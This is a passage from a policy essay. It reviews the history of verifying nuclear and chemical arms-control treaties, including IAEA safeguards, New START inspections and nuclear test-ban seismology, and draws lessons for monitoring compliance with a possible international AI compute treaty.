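The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to decide how much cheating its inspectors must be able to detect. Under the non-proliferation treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the inspectors check that none of it has gone missing. Because nobody can measure every gram in a factory, the agency defined a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also set deadlines for detecting a loss, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts.

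| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert it | Deadline for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | days to weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | days to weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

For the most sensitive material, the agency has traditionally aimed for a 90 percent chance of detection and accepted a false alarm rate of about 5 percent.

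Critics think the 8 kg significant quantity for plutonium is too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg. Measurement error at large plants is a bigger problem. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors there also have to rely on cameras and seals. Governments have accepted such verification as "adequate" for decades despite these gaps.

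An AI treaty would need similar figures. Under MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousand H100s would be one reasonable choice for the significant quantity. That many chips could finish a forbidden training run in about 29 days, so inspectors would have about as long to notice they were missing as they have for separated plutonium. Ten thousand missing chips could do it in under three days, which is shorter than any of the IAEA's deadlines.

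The AI figures would also go out of date. The agency has used 8 kg of plutonium as its threshold since the 1970s, because the amount a bomb needs depends mostly on physics. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, a significant quantity of 1,000 chips would fall to about 110 after two years, or to ten at IFP's tenfold rate.

Governments may not accept a 90 percent chance of detection for AI either. One undetected bomb wouldn't change much between two countries that have hundreds, but one undetected model might, because its owner can copy it. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) warn against planning verification around the worst case, but they admit that avoiding this gets harder as the possible consequences get worse.

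### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq passed its inspections for years while it worked on a bomb. Inspectors came to the Tuwaitha nuclear centre about twice a year and found all the fuel that Iraq had declared. They had no right to enter neighbouring buildings, where Iraqi scientists were secretly learning to enrich uranium. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it also planned to seize the declared fuel and build a bomb from it between inspections. Allied bombing interrupted that plan in January 1991. Inspectors discovered the rest of the programme only because Iraq lost the war and the Security Council gave them the right to go almost anywhere.

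The IAEA responded with a new agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it give the agency much more information and let inspectors visit undeclared places and take samples there. More than 140 states have accepted it. An AI treaty that only let inspectors into declared data centres would have the same weakness the protocol was meant to fix.

Inspections missed a real weapons programme in Iraq in the 1980s, and the much tougher ones after the 1991 war failed to convince Washington that the weapons were gone. Davis lists about 380,000 litres of botulinum toxin and 84,000 litres of anthrax spores that Iraq had made before the war. Iraq said it had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, but it had hidden so much that UN inspectors still had no confidence in this claim when Davis wrote in 1999. By March 2003, nuclear inspectors had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites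 without finding a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded that month, and its own investigators later found no stockpiles.

Inspectors quickly caught North Korea cheating. In 1992 it declared about 90 grams of plutonium, all of which it said it had separated on one occasion. Samples from its equipment showed that it had separated plutonium several times. The IAEA demanded a special inspection in February 1993, and the next month North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council only called on it to reconsider, with China abstaining.

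North Korea suspended its withdrawal, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze plutonium production while inspectors watched. The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the treaty in January 2003, and tested six bombs between 2006 and 2017. The quickest detection in these cases led to one of the worst outcomes, though the eight-year delay had some value. Anyone who sees AI verification as a way to buy time should probably count the freeze as a partial success.

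### A missile built from permitted tests

The 1987 INF Treaty had the most intrusive checks of its time. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five, then 10 a year for five, or 185 in all. Resident inspectors also watched one missile factory in each country, and the Americans used CargoScan at the Soviet one in Votkinsk. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban on these missiles was permanent.

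Russia began flight tests of a new cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty allowed tests beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. It also allowed tests at shorter ranges from a mobile launcher. In 2018 the American director of national intelligence said that Russia had done both with the same missile. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they produced a mobile missile with a forbidden range. A laboratory could do something similar by splitting a large training run into several smaller ones, each below an AI treaty's ceiling, so the treaty would have to define when separate runs count as one.

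The United States publicly accused Russia in July 2014, about six years after the tests began. More inspections of the old missile bases probably wouldn't have helped, because the new missile was somewhere else. American intelligence had to identify the violation from the tests. Russia denied the accusation, said the missile's range was 480 kilometres, and in turn accused the United States over its launchers in Romania. The United States didn't want to reveal how it knew, and NATO formally endorsed the finding only in December 2018.

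By then Russia had the missile in service. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019 and tested its own missile in the banned range sixteen days later. In Iklé's terms, this restored the balance without punishing Russia. The Trump administration left partly because of the violation and partly because it wanted to be free to match China, which had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles in that range.

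### Counting warheads until February 2026

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) took effect in 1994 and expired in December 2009. It limited each side to 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads under its counting rules and allowed 28 routine inspections a year at about 70 sites in the former Soviet Union. Its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011 and lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads. It allowed 18 inspections a year, but Russia had only about 35 sites left to inspect, so the number of inspections allowed per site rose slightly.

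Each side gave every missile and bomber a unique number and exchanged updated lists twice a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts opened it so the inspectors could count the covered warheads. Checking a random sample of a data centre's records works on the same principle. Suppose a country with 400 missiles secretly added a warhead to 40 of them. Ten random checks a year would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of the altered missiles within a year, and a 96 percent chance within three.

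Detecting the cheating within three years would have been soon enough, because 40 extra warheads hardly matter next to the 1,550 allowed. To gain a real advantage, a country would have had to alter many missiles, which would have made the cheating easier to detect. The same is true of an AI treaty only if a dangerous violation has to be large. A ceiling that lets inspectors ignore small clusters depends on the same assumption, which gets weaker as algorithms improve.

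The two sides carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. In August 2022 Russia refused to let inspections resume, and in February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to stay within the limits. The United States then withheld its own data and refused Russian inspectors. It could still count missile silos and submarines by satellite, but American officials later said they couldn't confirm that Russia had stayed below the warhead limit.

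New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but the United States wanted a "better" agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). By late September, the two countries had no nuclear arms control treaty in effect (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). Kimball says in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the United States, Russia and China are all modernising their arsenals, including by deploying more strategic weapons.

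Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their joint *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that they set no date for the dialogue and promised no cuts, and that Putin said the declaration wouldn't force anyone to comply. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'.

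Russia openly refused New START inspections during the war in Ukraine, and it and the United States then failed to agree on a replacement before the treaty expired. Secret cheating did not end the treaty, and better instruments would not have prevented the refusal or the failure to agree. This history supports critics who doubt that the great powers want an AI treaty, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they could verify compliance with one.

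### Syria and the unused inspection

In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, by the American government's estimate. The United States threatened air strikes, and the threat achieved more in ten months than years of diplomacy had. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014.

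Syria hadn't declared its whole chemical weapons program. Inspectors from the Chemical Weapons Convention's enforcement body soon found gaps and inconsistencies in its declaration, and in April 2017 a Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base the aircraft had flown from. A joint investigation by the UN and the convention's inspectors blamed Syria, and Russia then vetoed its renewal. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Inspectors got broad access only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and by the following spring they had more than 100 suspected sites to examine.

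The Chemical Weapons Convention has done better elsewhere. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and had destroyed them all by July 2023. Inspectors also visit private chemical plants, and made about 240 of these visits a year before the pandemic.

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site anywhere in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it. This right is much stronger than the one in MIRI's draft, which lets a single council member block a visit. Yet no state has used it since the convention took effect in 1997. A government that demands an inspection may be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing, and it risks facing a demand in return. Removing the veto from MIRI's draft would prevent a single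 council member from blocking inspections, but governments might still hesitate to ask for them.

### Do treaties usually work?

Six cases can't show how well treaties work on average. Steven Hoffman and colleagues tried to find out in "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects", which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. Hoffman explains the method in an article for Democracy Without Borders. Over ten years, his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. Only about 82 reported their results in enough detail for a meta-analysis, which combines separate studies to estimate an overall effect, one of the authors says in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*

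The evaluations covered the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Only trade and finance treaties made measurable progress towards their aims, according to *GSL publishes groundbreaking global legal epidemiological research*, from Hoffman's institute, the Global Strategy Lab. Hoffman and colleagues compared complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement, and found that only enforcement was associated with better results. The institute concludes in *Most existing international treaties do not work* that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement mechanisms.

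The study provides little evidence about arms control in particular, although its result seems to count against an AI treaty with good monitoring and no agreed penalties. The team's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists environment, finance, health, human rights, humanitarianism and trade as its policy areas, but not security. The method also needs many countries, so that researchers can compare those that joined a treaty with those that didn't. That comparison isn't possible for New START, which had only two members.

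The finding about transparency may not carry over either. In a human rights treaty, transparency often means that a government reports on itself, which is very different from foreign inspectors counting warheads. The finding about enforcement fits the cases here better, but it may partly reflect which treaties have enforcement, since governments probably accept penalties most readily in agreements they already value. Trade penalties are also unusually easy to use, because an injured country can raise its own tariffs without risking a war.

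### How far does AI resemble nuclear weapons?

Ankit Panda and Christopher David LaRoche, who both study nuclear policy, criticised the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026. In a podcast episode, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), they argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building an international framework. They have a point about putting domestic governance first, because a government that can't inspect its own laboratories has little evidence to offer a rival.

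*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. The differences between the two fields that come up most often are that software is harder to observe than nuclear material, private companies lead AI development, AI advances faster, and governments don't agree about the danger.

How easily cheating can be observed depends partly on what a treaty counts. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no real counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium, and that compute is only the closest equivalent. Chips emit no radiation, so inspectors can't find traces of them on a wall, as the IAEA did with plutonium in North Korea. Controlling chips also can't bring back a model's weights once somebody has published them. But the Soviet biological programme and the Iraqi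 enrichment programme stayed hidden even though they were physical, and large data centres may well be easier to find than either was.

Private ownership seems to be less of an obstacle to inspection than critics suggest. Chemical companies have accepted international inspectors since 1997, and operators of nuclear power stations accept them too. They tolerate inspections because these mostly don't interfere with their business. A chemical plant can keep selling solvents, but a limit on training would stop an AI laboratory from making the next version of its main product.

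Commercial value matters more than ownership. Nuclear warheads earn nothing, and both superpowers saved money by having fewer. Frontier models bring in revenue and help the rest of the economy, so every month of restraint is expensive even if nobody cheats. The National Institute for Public Policy sees a competition over industrial capacity, and thinks China would gain by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up.

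Speed seems to be the most damaging difference. The United States took about six years to accuse Russia openly over the 9M729, and the missile was still much the same threat by then. At the threefold yearly rate, the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall by a factor of more than 700 in that time. A treaty that took that long to expose a violation would no longer limit anything important. Years of argument like those that followed each nuclear discovery would be just as damaging.

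The last difference is mutual vulnerability. Daley points out that some nuclear agreements depend on both sides accepting rough parity and knowing that neither can escape destruction. He thinks a race that might give one side a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis, and he uses the nuclear analogy only for methods of verification. One of the works Hatz reviews suggests that the non-proliferation treaty became possible only after the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other. It attributes the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, to Soviet suspicion that the plan would preserve American dominance.

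The political scientist James Fearon disagrees about how much AI would change, arguing in his contribution to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that even artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level abilities) won't end mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, winning the AI race would not let a country dominate its nuclear-armed rivals, and ordinary penalties might be enough to deter cheating. How well the nuclear analogy holds therefore depends partly on a forecast about AI that nobody can check yet.

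### Inspecting an industry or inspecting a rival

Panda and McKeon complain that writers on AI often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification, safeguards and arms control. Under safeguards, an international agency, the IAEA, checks that a country's civilian industry isn't secretly making weapons. Under arms control agreements such as the INF Treaty and New START, rivals checked each other's weapons by rules they had negotiated.

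People who propose an "IAEA for AI" usually have the agency's safeguards in mind. But the non-proliferation treaty doesn't require the United States or China to accept IAEA safeguards, because it recognises them as nuclear-weapon states. They let the agency inspect only the civilian sites they choose to offer. Under a faithful copy of that system, inspectors would visit data centres in Thailand and Australia but not most of the important sites in California and Beijing.

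Safeguards would suit countries that host rented chips but have no frontier laboratories. An agency could compare chip registers with its inspectors' findings, set deadlines like those for plutonium, and visit undeclared buildings. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that countries without frontier laboratories might also be more trusted as inspectors, since they have no companies to favour and no models to improve with stolen secrets. It suggests Australia, though it concedes that Beijing wouldn't consider an American ally neutral.

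Arms control is the better model for a treaty between the United States and China. New START's unique identifying numbers, regular data exchanges and random checks of a few items would carry over to chips with fairly small changes. As under New START, each government would have to admit as many inspectors as it sent.

New START's ten-year term would not suit an AI treaty between two governments. A fixed ceiling on FLOP might be obsolete long before the ten years were up, so the governments would have to keep renegotiating it, and each renegotiation would give a dissatisfied government another chance to leave.

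## Did the means of verification come before political agreement?

Arms controllers spent decades developing ways to check treaties, and their longest effort was on nuclear tests. Governments began negotiating a test ban in 1958, when nobody knew how to reliably detect a small underground explosion. About ten years later they could, but they didn't sign a complete ban until 1996, and it still isn't in force. The table shows who paid for each step.

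| Date | Means of checking | Who paid | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | plan for a world network of about 170 posts | nobody, because nobody built it | formal negotiations |
| from 1959 | Project Vela, research on detecting tests | US government | the United States asked for fewer inspections |
| 1986 | three stations near the main Soviet test site | an American nonprofit and the Soviet side | Western instruments at a Soviet test site for the first time |
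| 1988 | Joint Verification Experiment | both governments | ratification of two older treaties in 1990 |
| from 1996 | worldwide monitoring network | member states | a working network, but no treaty in force |

### The experts in Geneva

The Soviet Union at first wanted to stop nuclear testing and arrange the checks later. The United States wanted the checks first because it feared that a closed society could test in secret. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts. The two sides misunderstood each other about the meeting's purpose, according to Richards and Zavales (1996) in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, a ban on all nuclear tests). The Soviets expected the experts to settle the details of a treaty that was bound to follow, while the Americans expected them to find out whether a treaty was possible.

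The experts met in Geneva that July and quickly agreed on how to detect tests in the air and the sea, which produce radioactive debris or sounds that travel a long way. A deep underground test produces only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The one accepted way to tell them apart was the direction the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it should first move down at some. But the operator of a station could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires, so Western experts refused to rely on stations that the Soviet Union ran by itself.

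The size of the network depended on how small a test it had to detect. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two young American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90 percent of events as large as a one-kiloton explosion. William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought would identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system based on his plan. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of events that the network couldn't identify. The Soviet estimate was 20 such events a year, and the American estimate was 100.

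At that point, the experts had data from only one contained underground test, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada. The United States carried out more tests in October 1958, and in January 1959 it told the Soviets that Penney's network would work reliably only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. According to Richards and Zavales, seismologists knew by the early 1970s that the true number in those two countries was about zero.

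The physicist Albert Latter then presented his theory of muffling a test in a huge cavity. He calculated that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, making a 300-kiloton explosion look like a one-kiloton one. Soviet officials asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to evade it. They also rejected the new Nevada data because the instruments weren't the ones the experts had specified. Bringing experts together hadn't kept politics out of the science. Barth (1998) reports in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the scientists disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and how to interpret data.

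### Project Vela

In March 1959 an American panel under Lloyd Berkner recommended spending about $18 million a year on seismology research, roughly $200 million in today's money, and another $12 million in each of two years on test explosions. The US government had previously given the whole field about $0.7 million a year. It then funded seismology at about the level the panel recommended, an increase of more than twentyfold.

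This became Project Vela, under the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). The National Academies list its original goals as detecting smaller explosions, telling them apart from earthquakes, and developing techniques for on-site inspection. Vela also paid for a worldwide network of standard seismographs, which grew to about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States. According to *Seismograph Diplomacy*, the United States presented the network to the host countries as basic science and didn't disclose its full surveillance purpose. The network did advance basic science, and its earthquake records helped geologists develop the theory of plate tectonics.

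Some of the research made a treaty look easier to verify. Seismologists counted Soviet earthquakes again and found about 40 shallow ones a year above magnitude 4.75, not the 100 they had expected. Putting instruments in deep boreholes made them five to ten times as sensitive. In May 1962, several of the new stations detected a French underground test in Algeria.

Other results were discouraging. In December 1961 the United States set off a three-kiloton explosion in a New Mexico salt dome. Its signals were stronger than those of an earlier five-kiloton test in Nevada, which was encouraging for detection. But seismologists estimated its depth as 130 kilometres when it was about 350 metres, so they would have classified it as an earthquake. Their estimate of its location was also so far off that inspectors following a rule the Soviets had proposed would have searched the wrong area.

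Muffling an explosion also turned out to be difficult. The United States planned to spend a year and $3.2 million excavating a cavity for a 100-ton explosion. By 1965 it had exceeded that budget and hadn't started construction, even though it didn't need to keep the work secret.

A treaty can go wrong when it limits something other than what governments care about, such as the seismic magnitude of a nuclear test instead of its explosive yield. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, and the Soviet Union accepted the threshold the following month. American experts at the time related magnitude m to yield Y in kilotons with the formula m = 3.9 + (2/3) × log Y, but later formulas gave very different yields for the same magnitude.

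| Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|
| American estimate, about 1960 | 19 kt |
| Nevada test site, measured by 1981 | about 10 kt |
| main Soviet test site, measured by 1992 | 2.5 kt |

The limit would have been about four times as strict for the Soviet Union as for the United States, because seismic waves travel better through the rock under the Soviet site. A ceiling on FLOP could have a similar flaw if one country's algorithms were much more efficient than the other's.

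### Three inspections or seven

The United States asked for 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory in 1960 and 1961. By late 1962 it was ready to accept eight to ten, partly because Vela's data suggested that only 10 to 15 Soviet events a year above magnitude 4.75 would remain unidentified. The Soviet Union offered three in 1961, then refused any, and offered two or three again after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

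Daley says that by early 1963 the disagreement was between three inspections and seven. Richards and Zavales give the same numbers for a separate dispute over how many unmanned seismic stations the Soviet Union would accept.

Suppose the Soviet Union carried out four secret tests in a year, and seismologists counted them among twelve suspicious events. If an inspection always exposed a test, inspecting three of the twelve events at random would have a 75 percent chance of exposing at least one test, and inspecting seven would have a 99 percent chance. If only one of the twelve events was a test, the chances would be 25 and 58 percent. Seismologists could help estimate these chances, but a government had to decide how many secret tests would matter and how sure it wanted to be of exposing one. Both governments also worried about spying, which had nothing to do with the quality of the seismographs.

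Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a complete ban even if the two sides had agreed on a number. In July 1963 Khrushchev offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The American delegation in Moscow made a last attempt at a complete ban and tried to arrange a meeting between its only seismologist and Soviet colleagues, but the Soviets said that all their seismologists were away or unavailable.

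Negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days. It contains no verification provisions, because each government assumed it could detect the banned tests with its own equipment. The United States launched the first pair of Vela satellites, designed to detect nuclear explosions in space, a week after the treaty took effect in October.

The treaty therefore banned the tests that governments could already detect and left out the ones they thought they couldn't. It ended most of the fallout but probably did little to slow weapons development. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had supported the treaty only on condition that the United States kept up an extensive underground testing programme and improved its monitoring.

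By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor a complete ban on nuclear tests to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, even without the worldwide network proposed in Geneva. That network would have made monitoring about ten times better. No complete ban followed soon afterwards, which suggests that missing technology was not the only obstacle.

### A limit and a disputed measurement

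President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains how the Americans chose that number. The head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow. Before the Soviets could reply, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised it to 150, because the defence secretary insisted on at least that much. Seismologists outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits.

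The Senate didn't approve the treaty until 1990, although both countries said they were keeping to it. For most of the 1980s, the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. These accusations stemmed largely from a calibration error. The American formula for estimating yield from seismic waves was based mainly on explosions in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. When the Americans applied it to their own 80-kiloton test in Alaska, it gave an estimate of 300 kilotons. Soviet tests needed a similar correction, but in 1977 an Air Force review panel recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, because it preferred to risk false accusations rather than miss a violation.

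Officials also exaggerated the remaining uncertainty. Measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons 95 percent of the time. The Defense Department told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a one-in-40 chance of measuring 150 or lower, and an equal chance of measuring above 600, so a government planning to cheat couldn't count on errors in its favour.

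More data would have reduced the uncertainty. Seismologists could combine different kinds of seismic wave, each with its own random errors. If one method is accurate to within a factor K, then Z independent methods of the same quality are accurate to within a factor of

F = e^(ln K / √Z)

so two methods reduce a factor of 2 to about 1.6, and three reduce it to 1.5. To use the other waves properly, seismologists needed stations inside the Soviet Union. The United States had proposed one near Moscow in 1979, and the Soviets agreed a few months later. By then the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and Washington decided that its export controls prevented it from supplying the equipment.

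### Private seismometers in Kazakhstan

An American nonprofit, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), arranged seismic monitoring that the US government had not. On 28 May 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country. American scientists installed the first instruments in Kazakhstan that July, about six weeks after the agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported this as the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site.

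NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the organisation's first-year costs at $2.4 million, or about $7 million today. NRDC hired the Scripps Institution in San Diego to install and run the instruments. The Soviets built the permanent stations, with 300-foot boreholes for seismometers that could detect explosions of a few tons on the test site, hundreds of times smaller than a one-kiloton bomb.

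NRDC campaigned for a test ban and wanted to show that verification was no obstacle to one, so it was not a neutral tester. It asked the US government to take over the project. The administration publicly criticized the project, though NRDC reported some quiet help from officials. Soviet seismologists were supposed to choose station sites in Nevada, but the government would let them visit only if they also watched an American test and a demonstration of its preferred measuring equipment. They declined, and NRDC went ahead without the visit.

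In August 1986, the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. NRDC credited its project with helping to persuade moderate members that the Soviet attitude had changed. Congress dropped the measure that autumn, just before a summit in Iceland. In 1987, members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey run 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union. The White House refused, even though officials were complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

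The project led to a more lasting programme. IRIS, an American university consortium, saw that the Soviet Union would now admit foreign seismologists. In April 1988 it and the Geological Survey started a joint programme with the Soviet Academy, with plans for about 20 stations. The US government backed this one.

In a Russian history of the 1986 project, Amramina and Pilipenko write that the test talks got moving again because of the project and the discovery that the allegations of Soviet violations were mistaken. van der Vink and Paine also think highly of the project, though Paine worked for NRDC. But Mikhail Gorbachev's government had already decided that it wanted a ban. It stopped testing in August 1985, nine months before it let NRDC in, and invited the United States to do the same. Private money made the Soviet offer more believable and gave Americans evidence they could use at home,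 but it probably couldn't have bought access from a Soviet leader who wanted to keep testing.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lowered an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and measured how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The United States and the Soviet Union each let the other use the method at one of its own tests, in Nevada in August 1988 and in Kazakhstan that September. The two governments paid for this Joint Verification Experiment, which brought dozens of Soviet scientists to the Nevada test site. Washington had kept NRDC's partners away from that site.

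At the Nevada test, CORRTEX measured a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. Soviet seismologists, using the distant measurements that American officials considered unreliable, got 140 kilotons, which was the planned yield according to the Soviet news agency TASS. The CORRTEX result was still within the method's stated accuracy of 30 percent, but by the standard the United States had applied to Soviet tests, its own test looked like a violation.

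CORRTEX also couldn't detect a secret test, because someone had to prepare the hole in advance. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some of his colleagues liked it for that reason, since working on a method that couldn't verify a complete ban would delay one. Even so, the experiment helped the governments finish new verification rules, and the Senate approved the 1974 treaty and a companion treaty unanimously in September 1990. The experiment also established that each country's inspectors could bring instruments onto the other's most secret test sites.

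### The network that got ahead of the treaty

The technical work for a complete ban had continued in the meantime. An international Group of Scientific Experts met in Geneva from 1976 and spent two decades designing and testing a shared monitoring system. Governments used its work when they negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996. Daley cites the group as evidence that joint testing can come before political agreement, but thinks two decades is too long for AI.

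The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories around the world. Governments have spent about $1 billion on the network, and the organisation that runs it has an annual budget of around $130 million. About 90 percent of the network is working. In 2006, when the network was much less complete, it detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which was smaller than one kiloton.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can take effect only after 44 named countries ratify it, and several haven't, including the United States and China. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. States built a verification network that works, but it didn't produce the political agreement needed to bring the treaty into force. The money wasn't wasted, since the network still deters secret tests and its data is widely shared.

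### What two industries did

Private companies played little part in test-ban verification, because governments owned the bombs. Chemical companies mattered much more to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors would visit their plants. Their main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, decided in the 1980s to help write the rules. In September 1989, industry representatives from many countries publicly supported a treaty at a conference in Canberra.

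Governments also ran trial inspections at working chemical plants before they finished the treaty. The first American one took place in 1989 at an Akzo plant in West Virginia. Companies contributed access and staff time, while governments organised the exercises. Negotiators learned from the trials what an inspector needed to see and which secrets a company could reasonably protect. The final treaty has rules for "managed access", under which a site can cover sensitive equipment or withhold papers if it offers other evidence of compliance.

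The companies had good commercial reasons to cooperate. They wanted to distance themselves from chemical weapons, and they wanted inspections they could accept. The treaty would also restrict trade with countries that stayed out. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the trade association warned that American companies could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the United States didn't join.

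From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The American drug industry's association, PhRMA, was willing to accept investigations of suspected violations but opposed routine visits to ordinary plants. A drug company may have spent years developing a microbe or a production process, and a visitor might learn something valuable from a small sample. The industry also had an unpleasant experience in 1994, when Russian officials visited Pfizer sites under an arrangement that followed the exposure of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

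In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft protocol. It said the inspections wouldn't catch cheats and would endanger trade secrets and American research on defending against biological weapons. Daley lists commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls among the disputes that caused the protocol to fail, so industry wasn't solely responsible. Industry's objections were influential partly because much of the government shared them.

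Industry's help was useful where companies expected to do better under a treaty than outside it, and where inspectors could check compliance without learning much else. Inspecting AI laboratories would be more like inspecting drug companies, because the laboratories' most valuable secrets are inside the systems that inspectors would want to examine. Some laboratories seem closer to the chemical companies, which wanted an agreement. But neither the chemical companies nor the drug companies built or paid for an inspectorate.

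### Is technology or political will holding up an AI treaty?

Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology says that nuclear agreements were impossible until people had built the technology to verify them. That is a decent explanation of why the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests. It doesn't explain why a treaty banning them wasn't signed until 1996, even though monitoring was good enough by the late 1960s.

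IFP makes the more limited claim that immature technology rules out narrow AI agreements, which would restrict only the most dangerous automated research. It wants ARPA's successor, DARPA, to run a verification programme modelled on Vela. IFP describes Vela as a project to verify the 1963 treaty, but Vela began four years before the treaty, which makes it a better precedent for IFP's proposal.

Amodo also cites Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment as models. It builds verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. But it says engineers need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most, such as whether a data centre is only running finished models or whether training follows an agreed recipe. Some tools are useful for only one kind of claim, so if nobody decides what a treaty should limit, engineers may build the wrong equipment, as CORRTEX was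 for a complete test ban.

The whole-lab inspection proposal published by AI Frontiers argues instead that foreign inspectors could verify a slowdown now, and that only political will is missing. It points out that Americans and Russians counted warheads by hand. Better tools could come later, during the years a slowdown would provide.

Panda and McKeon likewise think the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, at home as well as abroad, and expect the same for AI. They accept that technology also limited what inspectors could do. They urge technical work now, even if a deal looks unlikely, and propose an exchange between verification experts. Starting early is sensible because the work is slow and opportunities for a deal can be brief.

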